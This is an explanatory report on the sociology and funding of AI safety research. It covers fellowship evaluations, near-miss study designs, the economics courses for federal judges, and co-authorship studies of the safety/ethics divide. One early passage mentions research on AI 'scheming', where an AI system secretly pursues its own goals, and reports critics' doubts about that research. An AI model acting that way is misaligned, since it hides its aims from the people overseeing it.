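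Transformer gives some examples of the problems this may cause. Academics who study language software complained that newcomers to interpretability often rediscover existing methods because they don't read or attend the established venues. A group of researchers compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts about 50 years ago to teach apes language. They thought a small, tight-knit set of authors who already expected dangerous AI might be too ready to see it in ambiguous behaviour.

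The usual defence is that conferences are too slow. Hobbhahn pointed out that even the fastest take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. Peer review in computer science is also in a poor state, and some overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT. The field didn't entirely choose its isolation, either. According to Krueger, most academics dismissed this work as "very fringe" until quite recently. People who can't get a hearing at the established conferences tend to start their own forum, and they may keep it closed out of habit after other academics have changed their minds.

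These are good reasons to publish quickly, but not to skip outside checks afterwards. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, found little sign of such checks. None of the ten alignment papers in a pilot sample cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite one could be as high as 28%. Nine of the ten did discuss their own limitations seriously. Navaie coded the papers alone. The study also had no comparison group of ordinary machine learning papers, so the problem may not be specific to alignment.

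Some of the division may come from training rather than from funders or friendships. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Those with technical specialisms collaborated less across disciplines and tended to place less value on research with human participants. An engineer who has never run an interview study might avoid working with sociologists regardless of who funds the work. Co-authorship records are another way to measure this separation, and they don't depend on self-reports.

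AI companies can be closed in a different way, because they control what their staff publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for anything unflattering, and that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to be approved. Another former researcher there said that claims about how good AI would become were held to a much lower standard than claims about its dangers. Both accounts are anonymous and concern one company. If accurate, they describe more direct control over research than the complaints about EA-funded nonprofits do.

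It's hard to judge the harm insularity does by asking insiders. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked people in the field what mistakes their community had made and told them not to defer to others' opinions, but all the interviewees already took the risk of human extinction seriously. People who had left because they found the community unbearable, or its arguments weak, might have listed different mistakes.

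### Other ways in

Open Philanthropy's surveys provide little evidence about how people enter AI ethics, or how most of the industry's engineers chose their jobs, because those people mostly fell outside the group it wanted to study. The wording would have been a problem even if they had been included, because people who are asked what most increased the good they could do are unlikely to mention salary.

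Pay and equipment matter. Transformer reports that the average computer science doctoral student earns about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. In the early 2010s, DeepMind offered people interested in alignment more resources, research time and prestige than a university could. Krueger says many researchers still feel they have to be in industry to work on the most advanced models. In universities, safety research has become fashionable enough to attract students by itself. Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, called it a "super, super hot topic". In a paper about why academics had taken up one branch of safety research, she and a co-author mentioned free pizza, students who needed advisers and funders who needed grantees.

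For AI ethics, the interviews with Ahmed and others contain only scattered remarks about how people entered the field. Ahmed came to the study of AI safety through her research on China, after noticing that talk of an AI arms race was turning into talk of a race to build human-level AI. Jenna Burrell, who edited the special issue, has a computer science degree and entered the technology industry with an interest in designing products around their users. The philosopher Émile Torres spent ten years in the movements that Ahmed studies, working largely on AI safety, before turning to AI ethics and becoming one of the movements' fiercest critics. None of them credited a donor or a fellowship, but nobody had asked them to list their influences. A survey of promising recruits also leaves out critics like Torres.

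*New talent is coming to AI safety* includes interviews with 13 people who changed careers later, with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as law, technology and operations. They described moving into AI safety as the most complicated career change they had made. Some of the difficulty probably comes from the work itself, but a 40-year-old lawyer also can't join a student group and may not know anyone who could vouch for her to an employer like Altair.

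Comparing these groups fairly would require asking all of them the same question. Bo and colleagues had a suitable mix of participants, with 32 technical researchers, 26 people who study AI's social effects, 25 who work on governance and 10 who work on ethical theory. They asked about professional background, methods, views about risks and obstacles to research, but did not ask each person to name the four things that had most influenced their choice of field. The answers would have shown whether AI ethicists mention campus groups and generous donors as often as safety researchers do.

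## Whether fellowships and training change careers and decisions

Comparing applicants who narrowly won a fellowship with those who narrowly missed one might show whether the fellowship changed anyone's career, which alumni surveys can't do. AI safety programmes could make this comparison fairly easily, because they turn away most applicants and keep their scores and contact details.

Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, examined what 17 programmes, including MATS, Horizon and the Anthropic Fellows programme, publish about their results. None had published any comparison group. Programmes that mentioned what would have happened without them had asked participants for their opinion. Two of the 17 gave the response rate for the survey behind their results, and two printed caveats beside their main figure. One published a full cost per outcome. None had stated before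 a cohort began how it would measure success, which leaves a programme free to pick whichever measure looks best afterwards.

Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist with no stake in any of the programmes, used AI tools to find their figures and checked each one against the live page. She found some of the highest success rates in advertisements. LASR Labs, a research programme, claimed only in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. Talos, a policy fellowship, gave its 70% success rate (58 of 83 alumni) only in an appeal for donations. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses and has raised $35 million, reports that a quarter of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't define such a role or say how many graduates it counted.

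AI Safety Camp, which has a small budget and has never had a grant from a major funder, was the only programme that had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Thomas-Walters concluded that programmes with more money tended to share less, though she counts MATS, which is well funded, among the most open. Funders clearly haven't made published comparisons a condition of large grants, since Kairos, another organisation that trains people for the field, raised $50 million on the basis of what it called a "shallow retrospective" of around 80 people.

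### How programme staff responded

Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that AI Safety Camp had commissioned its assessment because it was struggling to raise money, and that better-funded programmes had less reason to commission one. He is probably right about the incentive, but that gives donors a reason to ask for better evidence.

Kidd also said that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into AI safety as fast as possible, and doesn't aim to be the reason every participant gets hired. He pointed to an alumni survey in which 10% said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% by one to six months. Speed is a reasonable goal if very powerful AI is only a few years away. A programme could measure it by recording how long accepted and narrowly rejected applicants take to find their first safety job.

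Coefficient Giving has evaluated MATS in detail several times, according to Kidd, but has never published the results. He suggested that its grantmakers might judge such work better than an outside evaluator because they understand the research. When others objected, he agreed that a capable independent team would be better. Because the evaluations are unpublished, outsiders can't tell whether any of them tracked what happened to rejected applicants. Coefficient Giving also has some interest in finding that its own grants worked.

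One commenter proposed that MATS choose fellows by lottery from its best applicants for one round. Kidd objected that time is too short for MATS to accept a weaker cohort. Mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, and he doubted that the best mentors would accept fellows they hadn't chosen. He added that the most valuable results, such as new organisations, take 6 to 18 months to appear.

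These are good arguments against a lottery, but they don't apply to a study of past applicants. MATS already knows whom it accepted and rejected in 2023 and 2024, and their careers since then are largely public. Such a study wouldn't take up mentors' time or weaken a cohort. A programme might run the analysis privately and publish it only if the result was flattering. To prevent this, it could publish its method in advance and have the careers classified by someone who doesn't know which applicants were accepted. It would also need a proper basis for using applicants' scores, since people supplied their information to apply for a place, not to take part in research.

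The audit has already had some effect. ML4Good, a training programme outside the 17, published its own impact assessment soon afterwards and said it aimed to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

### Would the employer have hired someone just as good?

Suppose a near-miss study showed that a fellowship doubled its fellows' chances of getting a safety job. The field might still be no larger, because each fellow who got a job may have beaten another good candidate to it. Thomas-Walters points out that a placement adds to the field only if the fellow would not have got there anyway and the employer could not have found someone equally good. As a rough formula:

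*people added = placements × share of fellows who would not have got there × share of those jobs that no equally good candidate would have filled*

Suppose 100 fellows have safety jobs, and 40 of them would otherwise be doing something else. If employers would have found equally good people for 30 of those 40 posts, the programme has added 10 people to the field and changed who got the other 30 jobs. This is a simplification, since a runner-up may take a different safety job or leave the field.

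None of the 17 programmes had published anything on this. The closest evidence Thomas-Walters found came from 80,000 Hours, which reported 15 cases in which an organisation hired someone it had not otherwise been considering. She suggests asking hiring managers, when they make a hire, who else was on the shortlist and what they would have done if the successful candidate had not applied.

The effect of these programmes probably varies a lot by job. In a review of the field cited by Thomas-Walters, Weronika Żurek finds shortages of senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers, and estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. If she is right, employers can usually find another promising junior researcher, and a programme that trains one more adds little. Programmes may still save employers time by identifying good candidates.

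An equally skilled replacement may also have different opinions, which matters more in policy than in most research. Suppose the committee that hired Ana, one of the two invented aides, would otherwise have hired an equally able lawyer who opposed the AI bill. The fellowship would have added no expertise to Congress, but it would have changed the advice the committee received. A programme could therefore score zero on the formula and still affect policy through the people it chooses.

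### How a near-miss comparison works

Suppose a programme scores its applicants out of 100 and accepts everyone with at least 70. Applicants with 71 are probably very similar to those with 69, and a different reader might have reversed their scores.

A *regression discontinuity* design makes a near-miss comparison more exact. The researcher plots each applicant's later outcome against their score, fits one line to the people below the cutoff and another to the people above it, and measures the gap between the lines at the cutoff. The slopes account for higher-scoring applicants tending to do better anyway. With few applicants, the researcher may have to skip the lines and compare the people in a narrow band on each side of the cutoff.

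Some evidence suggests that scores near the cutoff are mostly noise. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior AI safety researchers on a ten-point scale, early on and again later. The average rating hardly changed, but the individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points. The two who did best had initially been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

Small numbers are the main difficulty. Take 40 invented applicants just above a cutoff and 40 just below it. Two years later, 26 of the accepted applicants (65%) and 20 of the rejected ones (50%) work on AI safety. The estimated effect is 15 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is:

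*1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 40 + 0.50 × 0.50 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.21, or 21 points*

The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −6 to 36 percentage points, so the programme may have slightly discouraged people from entering the field or made them much more likely to enter it. If the true effect were 15 points, a study of this size would have just over a one in four chance of detecting it. To have an 80% chance, it would need about 170 people in each group.

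Few programmes have 170 fellows close enough to the cutoff. If each cohort had 15, reaching that number would take 12 cohorts, or four years at MATS's current rate of three cohorts a year. Thomas-Walters therefore proposes combining data from several programmes. This would produce results much sooner, but it would estimate the average effect of quite different programmes and couldn't show which of them worked.

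Two features of AI safety fellowships would complicate such a study. MATS has no single cutoff because each mentor ranks applicants separately, so a researcher would have to compare the last applicant each mentor accepted with the next person on that mentor's list. Many rejected applicants also go on to a similar programme. If half the applicants who narrowly missed a place at MATS later attended another fellowship that worked equally well, the comparison would find only about half the effect of attending a fellowship rather than none.

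Even a very large near-miss study would measure the effect only on marginal applicants, those who barely got in or barely missed. An ML4Good staff member argued that this misses most of the programme's value. In a class of 15, they expect the best three to achieve more than the other 12 combined, and a near-miss study would leave those three out. Thomas-Walters replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may make the most difference near the cutoff.

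Either could be right, perhaps depending on what an outstanding applicant gets from the programme. Someone with several job offers probably doesn't need help getting hired, but might still meet a co-founder there. The near-miss result would be most useful to a donor deciding whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, and much less useful for deciding whether the programme should exist.

### Fellowships and grants outside AI

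Researchers have made such comparisons for other fellowships and grants. *Getting Your Foot in the Door*, a study from Harvard's People Lab by Sciepura, Wall and Linos, used public career profiles to track 2,141 applicants to four American public service fellowships over 19 years. One of the four was the Presidential Management Fellows Program, which recruited people with advanced degrees into the federal government.

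They compared fellows with *finalists*, who reached the last stage but did not become fellows, using a method called *difference-in-differences*. In an invented example, the share working in government rises from 20% before applying to 70% afterwards among fellows, and from 15% to 35% among finalists. The estimated effect is the 50-point rise minus the 20-point rise, or 30 percentage points. The method removes any fixed difference between the groups, but it assumes that without the fellowship both would have changed by the same amount.

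The actual estimate was also 30 points. The People Lab's *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows' career trajectories?* found that fellows were that much more likely than finalists to hold a government job in the year after the fellowship. The gap then shrank but remained statistically significant for at least eight years after the fellowship began. Finalists were about as likely to be employed, but more of them worked in universities, consulting, law or business. The fellowships seem to have drawn people into government from other sectors, and some of the effect lasted too long to be explained only by fellows entering government earlier.

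The true effect may be smaller than 30 points because finalists were not strictly near misses. The People Lab's *Getting your foot in the door* (2025), a policy brief on the study, defines them as people whom a programme either turned down or failed to place, depending on the organisation. Selectors may have picked people partly because they were keener to work in government, and people whom no agency wanted were less likely to work there for that reason alone. Comparing earlier careers can't fully correct for either problem.

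This is still the best available evidence on how a programme such as Horizon might affect careers, since Horizon also places people in government who could work elsewhere. It makes it less plausible that such fellowships only select people who would have entered government anyway. It is less informative about MATS, whose fellows have often decided on AI safety before they apply and can enter the field through several similar programmes.

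*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) came closer to a true near-miss comparison. It examined a Dutch grant of up to €250,000 for recent PhD graduates. Review scores alone determined who won, with a hard cutoff. Of the applicants just above the cutoff, 26% later won the next grant up, compared with 10% of those just below. After eight years, the narrow winners had received about €180,000 more in further funding, and 28% had become full professors, compared with 19% of those who narrowly missed.

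The early grant didn't measurably improve their research. Narrow winners and narrow losers had similar publication and citation records both before and after the competition. Part of the gap in later funding arose because fewer narrow losers applied for the later grant (40%, compared with 59% of narrow winners). They were no more likely to have left academia or the country.

Narrow losers who applied for the later grant succeeded 25% of the time. If 59% of all narrow losers had applied and done equally well, about 15% would have won it, which would close roughly 5 points of the 16-point gap. The rest of the gap might come from the prestige of the first grant, or from better proposals by people who had more time to write them. A later replication across 14 funding programmes in Europe and North America found a much smaller gap near the cutoff, 20% against 18%, and again found that winners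 were more likely to reapply.

This matters for AI safety because its funders and programmes also look at one another's choices. If a first fellowship makes a second grant more likely without improving the person's work, small early decisions by a few selectors could shape who is still in the field ten years later. In that case, a near-miss study should track rejected applicants' later applications as well as their jobs. If many of them give up after one rejection, an encouraging letter might keep some of them in the field at almost no cost.

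### A study of an EA conference

The closest study of this kind within effective altruism (EA) is a survey about a conference held in Melbourne in September 2023. Fodor and Tidmarsh, who helped organise the conference, surveyed attendees beforehand and six months later. They put the same questions to non-attendees from the Australian EA mailing list and elsewhere. Seventy-eight people completed both surveys, which covered donations, friendships, job applications and how much priority EA should give to various causes, including AI risk.

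Of 20 numerical measures, only donations changed significantly more in one group than in the other. Non-attendees reported giving much less in the second survey, while attendees reported giving about the same. Fodor and Tidmarsh think this result is spurious, because some people donate once a year in June and the second survey didn't cover that month. When they removed the likely annual donors, the gap fell from A$1,306 to A$341 and was no longer significant. Testing 20 measures also makes it quite likely that one will appear significant by chance.

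The result is some evidence that a weekend with other effective altruists doesn't transform what most people believe. But the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. One reader estimated that it had only about a 23% chance of detecting a typical small change, and would have needed around 200 people in each group. The groups were also quite different to begin with. Attendees averaged 12.9 friends in the movement, compared with 4.9 for the others, and were much more likely to be applying for EA jobs.

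The events team at the Centre for Effective Altruism welcomed the study but said it was unlikely to change their approach. They believe most of the value comes from a few people who find a new job or collaborator, and that a survey of 38 attendees would probably miss them. This may be true but is hard to test, since the survey results would look much the same if the conference had changed nobody's career. Fodor and Tidmarsh suggested randomly admitting half of about 60 borderline applicants to a larger conference. This would make the groups comparable, but 30 people in each would again be too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

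### Economics courses for American judges

The best evidence on whether training changes officials' decisions, as opposed to their careers, comes from outside AI. From 1976 until the late 1990s, the Law and Economics Center, an academic body led by the legal scholar Henry Manne, taught US federal judges a course in economics that lasted about two weeks. The course was usually held at a beach resort, and the centre paid all the expenses. By 1990, about 40% of federal judges had attended.

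Much of the money came from business. The Intercept's *Corporate-Funded Judicial Boot Camp Made Sitting Federal Judges More Conservative* (2018) cites a 1980 Washington Post report that listed 105 corporate donors to the centre, including Exxon, Ford and Pfizer, which often had cases in the federal courts. Manne later recalled writing to 11 large companies with a pitch that stressed antitrust law, and getting $10,000 from each. Most of the judges the Post quoted said they hadn't known about the corporate money and that it wouldn't affect their decisions.

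*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2026) tested whether the course changed how judges ruled. It compared judges who attended in different years, because judges who attended and judges who never did had already been moving in different directions. If one judge went in 1980 and another in 1985, the second judge's rulings in the early 1980s show roughly how the first might have ruled without the course.

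This works only if the year of attendance had little to do with a judge's changing opinions. The admission rules make this more likely. Butler (1999), in *The Manne Programs in Economics for Federal Judges*, explains that the centre invited every federal judge and admitted them in order of application, partly so that nobody could accuse Manne of recruiting judges whom donors wanted to reach. Butler once ran the centre and was a friend of Manne's, so he is not a neutral source, but Ash and colleagues found that a judge's party didn't predict the year of attendance. For many years the course was full, so some judges had to wait for a later one. Courts also assign most cases at random, so it is unlikely that judges ruled differently because they got different cases.

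After the course, appeal judges used more economic language in their opinions and became about 16 or 17 percentage points more likely to vote against federal labour and environmental agencies. Trial judges became about 6 percentage points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison.

These are large effects for two weeks of teaching, and the evidence for them has some weaknesses. Judges' votes on the agencies had already started to shift in the three years before they took the course, possibly because judges who were becoming more sceptical of regulation chose to sign up. Ash and colleagues say they can't fully rule out this explanation, although the earlier shift disappears in several versions of the analysis while the effect of the course remains. The voting result also disappears when courts with more cases get more weight. And because the comparison judges eventually took the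 course too, the method provides little evidence about long-term effects.

The estimates have also changed between drafts. The 2018 version, as The Intercept reported it, put the shift in votes against the agencies at about 5 points. It attributed 28% to 42% of the rise in judicial conservatism to the course, and concluded that trained judges influenced colleagues who had never attended. The later version reports a larger shift in votes but little sign of any spread to colleagues, and attributes only about 10% of the rise to the course. On the most cautious figure, the course made conservative votes in economic cases 5 points more likely. Multiplying that by the roughly 40% of appeal judges who attended gives 2 points of a 20-point rise.

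The direction of the change is more certain than its size, and the change fits what the judges were taught. The rise in prison sentences was smaller and not statistically significant for drug offences, which is consistent with the views of Milton Friedman, one of the best-known lecturers, who argued for legalising drugs. Ash and colleagues found no clear effect on antitrust, the subject of Manne's pitch to companies, but they had only about 100 cases.

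Manne said he taught economics as a science and let judges decide how to use it. Paul Samuelson, a prominent liberal, was one of the lecturers, and judges appointed by both parties praised the course. But George Priest, a law professor who taught on it, recalled that Manne kept liberal economists to basic topics and away from public policy, so a politically mixed list of speakers is weak evidence that a course is balanced.

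None of this shows that the judges ruled worse afterwards. Econlib's *Ideas Have Consequences*, by an economist who has attended another of the centre's programmes, argues that the training improved judges' rulings by helping them understand expert evidence. An earlier study gives this some support, since it found that parties appealed trained judges' antitrust decisions less often. But Ash and colleagues found that other judges did not cite the trained judges' opinions more after the course. People will probably see the change as education if they think the agencies were overreaching, and as capture if they think the agencies were protecting workers and rivers.

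The course may also have worked partly through the contacts it created. The centre kept sending judges material and inviting them to other events, and Republican-appointed judges who attended became more likely to join the Federalist Society, a conservative legal network. If these later contacts explain much of the course's effect, a donor who funds a course is also paying for a way to stay in touch with the people who attend.

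### What applies to AI policy

The judges study weakens a common defence of AI fellowships and industry briefings, that the donor never tells anyone what to think. No one has shown that a donor told these judges how to rule, and their lifetime appointments gave them little reason to please one. Their decisions still seem to have moved in a direction that many of the donors would have liked. A funder can probably influence policy by choosing what officials learn, without coordinating with them. This applies equally to a foundation that pays for training on catastrophic risk and to the companies that hosted congressional aides in Austin.

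The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over. Federal judges could apply what they had learned directly in their rulings, while a legislative aide advises a member, who also listens to party leaders and voters. The judges applied for a general economics course and were not chosen for their opinions. People who apply for an AI policy fellowship usually care about AI already, so there may be less to change. The lecturers taught the basics of an established discipline, but training on AI risk covers questions on which experts disagree, so listeners may be harder to persuade.

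Short courses for officials already in their jobs are the closest match. Manne's centre ran one for congressional aides in 1975, before it taught any judges. A company or charity running an AI course for aides could test whether it worked by allocating places by lottery, then comparing the offices of aides who won places with the offices of those who didn't. It might count how many members of Congress in each group sponsored an AI bill in the following year.

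A lottery for places on an AI course for congressional aides would also produce too little data. Ash and colleagues could study about 200,000 appeal cases because each judge voted many times on similar questions. Congress has held few votes on AI, so each office would supply only one or two results. If about half of the offices without a place would sponsor a bill anyway, the lottery would need about 340 of the 535 offices in Congress to reliably detect a 15-point effect. Far fewer are likely to have an aide who can spare two weeks for the course.

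## What publication and co-authorship records show

AI researchers publish many thousands of papers a year, and each paper lists its authors, usually their employers and sometimes their funders. Several studies have used this information to measure how separate AI safety is from AI ethics and how much influence companies have on AI research. Their results depend heavily on how each study classified papers and people.

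### How a co-authorship network works

A co-authorship network links two people if they have written a paper together. Suppose Carla, Dev and Emma write a paper on AI safety, Farid and Grace write one on AI ethics, and Emma and Farid write one together. The three-author paper creates three links and the other two papers create one each, for a total of five.

The simplest measure is the share of ties that join people on the same side, which is four out of five (80%). The share is lower for each side alone, at three out of four for safety and one out of two for ethics, because the one tie between the sides, Emma and Farid's, counts in both sides' totals but only once in the overall total.

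Emma and Farid are *bridging authors* because every chain of co-authors from Carla to Grace passes through them. To measure how concentrated this bridging is, researchers find the shortest chain between each safety author and each ethics author, then count how many of these chains pass through a few well-connected people.

Large teams can distort co-authorship measures. A paper with 20 authors creates 190 ties, as many as 190 two-author papers by different pairs. A tie also doesn't show why two people worked together, which could be because they share a funder, an office or an opinion.

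### The divide between AI safety and AI ethics

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, built a co-authorship network from papers at 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They searched 102,329 papers for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms and kept the 11,831 that matched. They then used a language model to select, from titles and abstracts, the 6,442 papers that were mainly about one of the two fields. Of these, 2,874 contained only safety terms, 2,959 contained only ethics terms and 609 contained both. The network covers the 4,564 people with at least two of these papers, or 22% of all authors.

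In this network, 83.1% of ties were between people on the same side. The share was 73.5% among ties involving a safety researcher and 68.2% among those involving an ethics researcher. If the same people had paired up regardless of side, about 51% of ties would have been within a side, so the division looks large.

Some of the separation between safety and ethics authors comes from the method, though. Roytburg and Miller labelled authors by the terms in their papers, and used the same papers to identify ties between them. Two people who wrote all their papers together get identical labels, so their tie always counts as within a side. Someone with only safety papers can never have a tie to someone with only ethics papers, because any paper they shared would have to be both. Every tie between the two sides must therefore involve someone whose papers contain terms from both lists. Such people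 make up 51% of the network, which is hard to reconcile with two isolated communities. Labelling each author by employer, or by papers written without the co-author in question, would give a fairer test.

The finding about bridging authors is weaker. The best-connected 5% of authors, about 228 people, were on 88.1% of the shortest chains between the two sides. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was 86.4%. A few prolific people connect the whole network, as they probably do in most sciences, and this has little to do with the split between safety and ethics.

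Roytburg and Miller also describe the connection as extremely fragile, because removing the 100 best-connected authors left none of the chains passing through the top 1%, but the same thing happened in both of their randomised networks. Removing authors did increase the separation, with the share of ties within a side rising to 89.7% without the top 200 authors and 90.7% without the top 400.

Distances between authors give similarly mixed results. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. The share was even lower for pairs of ethics researchers, at 15.0%, so part of the distance between the two groups reflects how scattered ethics research is.

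The results probably also depend on the choice of terms. In a test on 225 papers, the safety terms matched 41% of papers outside the field and the ethics terms matched 56%. The language model removed irrelevant papers well, but the terms still determined whether a relevant paper counted as safety or ethics. The ethics list included "AI governance" and "AI regulation", so a GovAI paper about licensing advanced models could count as ethics. The safety list included "human feedback", so a paper by engineers who used people's ratings to make a chatbot more polite could count as safety. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that different categories could change their numbers. An easy check would be to sort the papers by the category the language model gave each one and see how much the 83.1% changes.

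The study also left out preprints, which many safety researchers rely on. It used no funding data, so it can't show whether safety researchers with grants from Coefficient Giving are more isolated than those without.

### When a list of laboratories defines the field

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the text of 3,555 papers. The 1,775 ethics papers were the complete output of two conferences, AIES and FAccT. Safety has no equivalent conference, so the safety set combined an earlier collection of peer-reviewed papers with work by some individual researchers and 35 organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Redwood Research, FAR.AI and GovAI.

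Choosing papers by employer is a reasonable way to study what well-known safety organisations write about, but it biases a study of who does safety research. Redwood, FAR.AI and GovAI all have grants from Coefficient Giving, so a high share of Coefficient-funded papers in this sample would partly reflect the decision to include those organisations.

A list of laboratories can also exaggerate how isolated a field is if it leaves out the researchers most likely to collaborate outside the field. Suppose researchers write 1,000 safety papers, 300 of them at listed laboratories and 700 elsewhere. Ethics researchers co-write 10% of the laboratory papers and 40% of the others. Overall, 31% of the papers have an ethics co-author, but a sample taken only from the listed laboratories would put the share at 10%.

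A sample that defines ethics by two conferences would lose researchers who started publishing elsewhere, even if they still studied the same topics. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) followed the same language-technology researchers over time as they moved towards general machine learning conferences. It attributed 58% of the shift to people sending work on the same topics to different places.

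Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's main result is that 95.4% of the papers were "disengaged" from the other field. They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between safety and ethics, but their measure doesn't capture intent. A language model scored how much each paper discussed the other field and how much it combined the two, and low scores on both counted as disengagement. A paper on bias in hiring software would count as disengaged if it discussed only that topic. Most papers in any two neighbouring fields might also count as disengaged, and the study didn't compare another pair of fields.

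The other 163 papers are more informative. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's approach outright (1.48% against 0.34%), while safety papers were more likely to combine the two. The 59 papers that did most to connect the fields often dealt with whose values an AI system should follow. None of them dealt with making systems robust against attack, which 20% of the disengaged papers covered. This suggests that the division is partly between technical and moral questions, which fits Bo and colleagues' finding that technical researchers collaborate less across disciplines.

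Funding may still contribute. One person told Bo and colleagues that, at a conference meant to bring the two fields together, "the safety groups have money and presence". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also think funding may drive some of the hostility, but they didn't study it. They disclose that Kasirzadeh has a post at Google DeepMind, one of the listed organisations, and a grant from Schmidt Sciences.

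### Companies and their research

People worried about company money in universities before the current argument about effective altruism. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compared technology companies' support for academics with the tobacco industry's. They searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Of the 33 who had published on AI ethics and whose funding was known, 19 (58%) had received money directly from a large technology company at some point. Counting past jobs and graduate scholarships raised this to 32.

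Abdalla and Abdalla couldn't determine the funding of another 16 ethics professors, so the true share with direct funding was between 39% and 71%. The share was also 58% among AI professors in general, so there was no sign that companies were singling out people who studied ethics. Abdalla and Abdalla did not claim that the companies intended to influence academics. Lawsuits had forced the release of documents showing the tobacco industry's intent, but nothing similar existed for technology companies. The best evidence of direct control in their paper came from leaked documents in which Google told its own scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research.

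Hiring and computing power give companies influence without any grants. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites a 2023 *Science* article by Nur Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, which found that 70% of new PhDs were going straight into industry. Earlier work by Ahmed and Wahed, summarised in *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), linked unequal access to computing power with the growing presence of large companies and elite universities at top conferences, where they were crowding out other universities. Even a professor who has never taken company money may therefore choose topics that don't need expensive computers.

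*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares five AI companies with six American universities, using 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. It divides the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so if two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got half the paper and half its citations. The companies had 1,527 papers and 119,845 citations, or 78 citations per paper. The universities had 3,578 papers and 78,858 citations, or 22 per paper.

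These averages depend on a few highly cited papers. Strauss and colleagues note that their data omit one OpenAI paper with 13,000 citations, which would have raised the company's total by 73%. A paper can also be cited often because it introduced a model or tool that others use, which is a different kind of influence from persuading them of its argument.

Strauss and colleagues argue that companies severely neglect the risks of AI products already in use. They searched titles and abstracts for words connected with eight such subjects and found them in only about 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. The difference between companies and universities varies by subject.

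| Subject | Share of university papers | Share of company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Misinformation | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Finance | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Accuracy, including made-up answers | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Audits and disclosure | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Advertising and hiring | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Copyright | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Companies published proportionally less than universities on misinformation but twice as much on accuracy. Commercial incentives could explain both, since customers complain about made-up answers while research on misinformation mostly brings bad publicity. The gap in medicine has a more innocent explanation, because several of these universities have their own hospitals. Some of the remaining differences are based on fewer than ten company papers.

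Strauss and colleagues blame commercial pressure and a philosophy focused on existential risk, but their data can't separate the two. They disclose funding from the Omidyar Network, one of the foundations in the Humanity AI coalition, which wants to curb AI companies' influence. Their conclusion suits that funder, just as a reassuring study of chatbots would suit Anthropic. In both cases, readers should check the numbers before drawing conclusions from who funded the work.

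### What papers disclose about their funding

An author's employer is easy to see, but funding usually appears only in the acknowledgements, if at all. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch et al., 2025) examines the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten leading conferences. The share that acknowledged company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. From 2018 to 2022, the median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers that listed none.

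Some of their other claims are less convincing. They report that 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, against 4% of those with other funding, but the percentages aren't comparable because the threshold was 570 citations for company-funded papers and 893 for the others. They also call company-funded research increasingly insular, yet it favoured papers with the same type of funding by only 2 percentage points, less than the other two groups did. Finally, they take a correlation of 0.133 between funding and citations to mean that funding explains 13.3% of the variation. The correct figure is the square of the correlation, about 1.8%.

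The study provides almost no evidence about philanthropy because Gnewuch and colleagues grouped foundations with governments. A paper funded by Coefficient Giving would look the same in their data as one funded by the European Union. The original list of funders is public, so someone could separate foundations from governments and ask the same questions about EA-linked money.

Acknowledgements also leave out many industry ties. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature* and related journals for authors who had recently worked for, received money from or collaborated with Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. It found such ties for 49% of the articles, but only 20% of the 295 disclosed them. Of the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42% had at least one such tie.

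One author's tie is enough to count a whole article towards the 49%, so the figure is less dramatic than it sounds. Only 21% of authors had a tie, and if ties were spread at random, an article by three authors would have about a 51% chance of including at least one author with a tie. Collaboration was the most common type, and many scientists may not realise they should declare a paper they wrote with a Microsoft employee three years earlier. The figures could still understate how common undisclosed money is. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked journal editors' CVs, they found that other public records had revealed only 14% of the years in which a company funded the editors.

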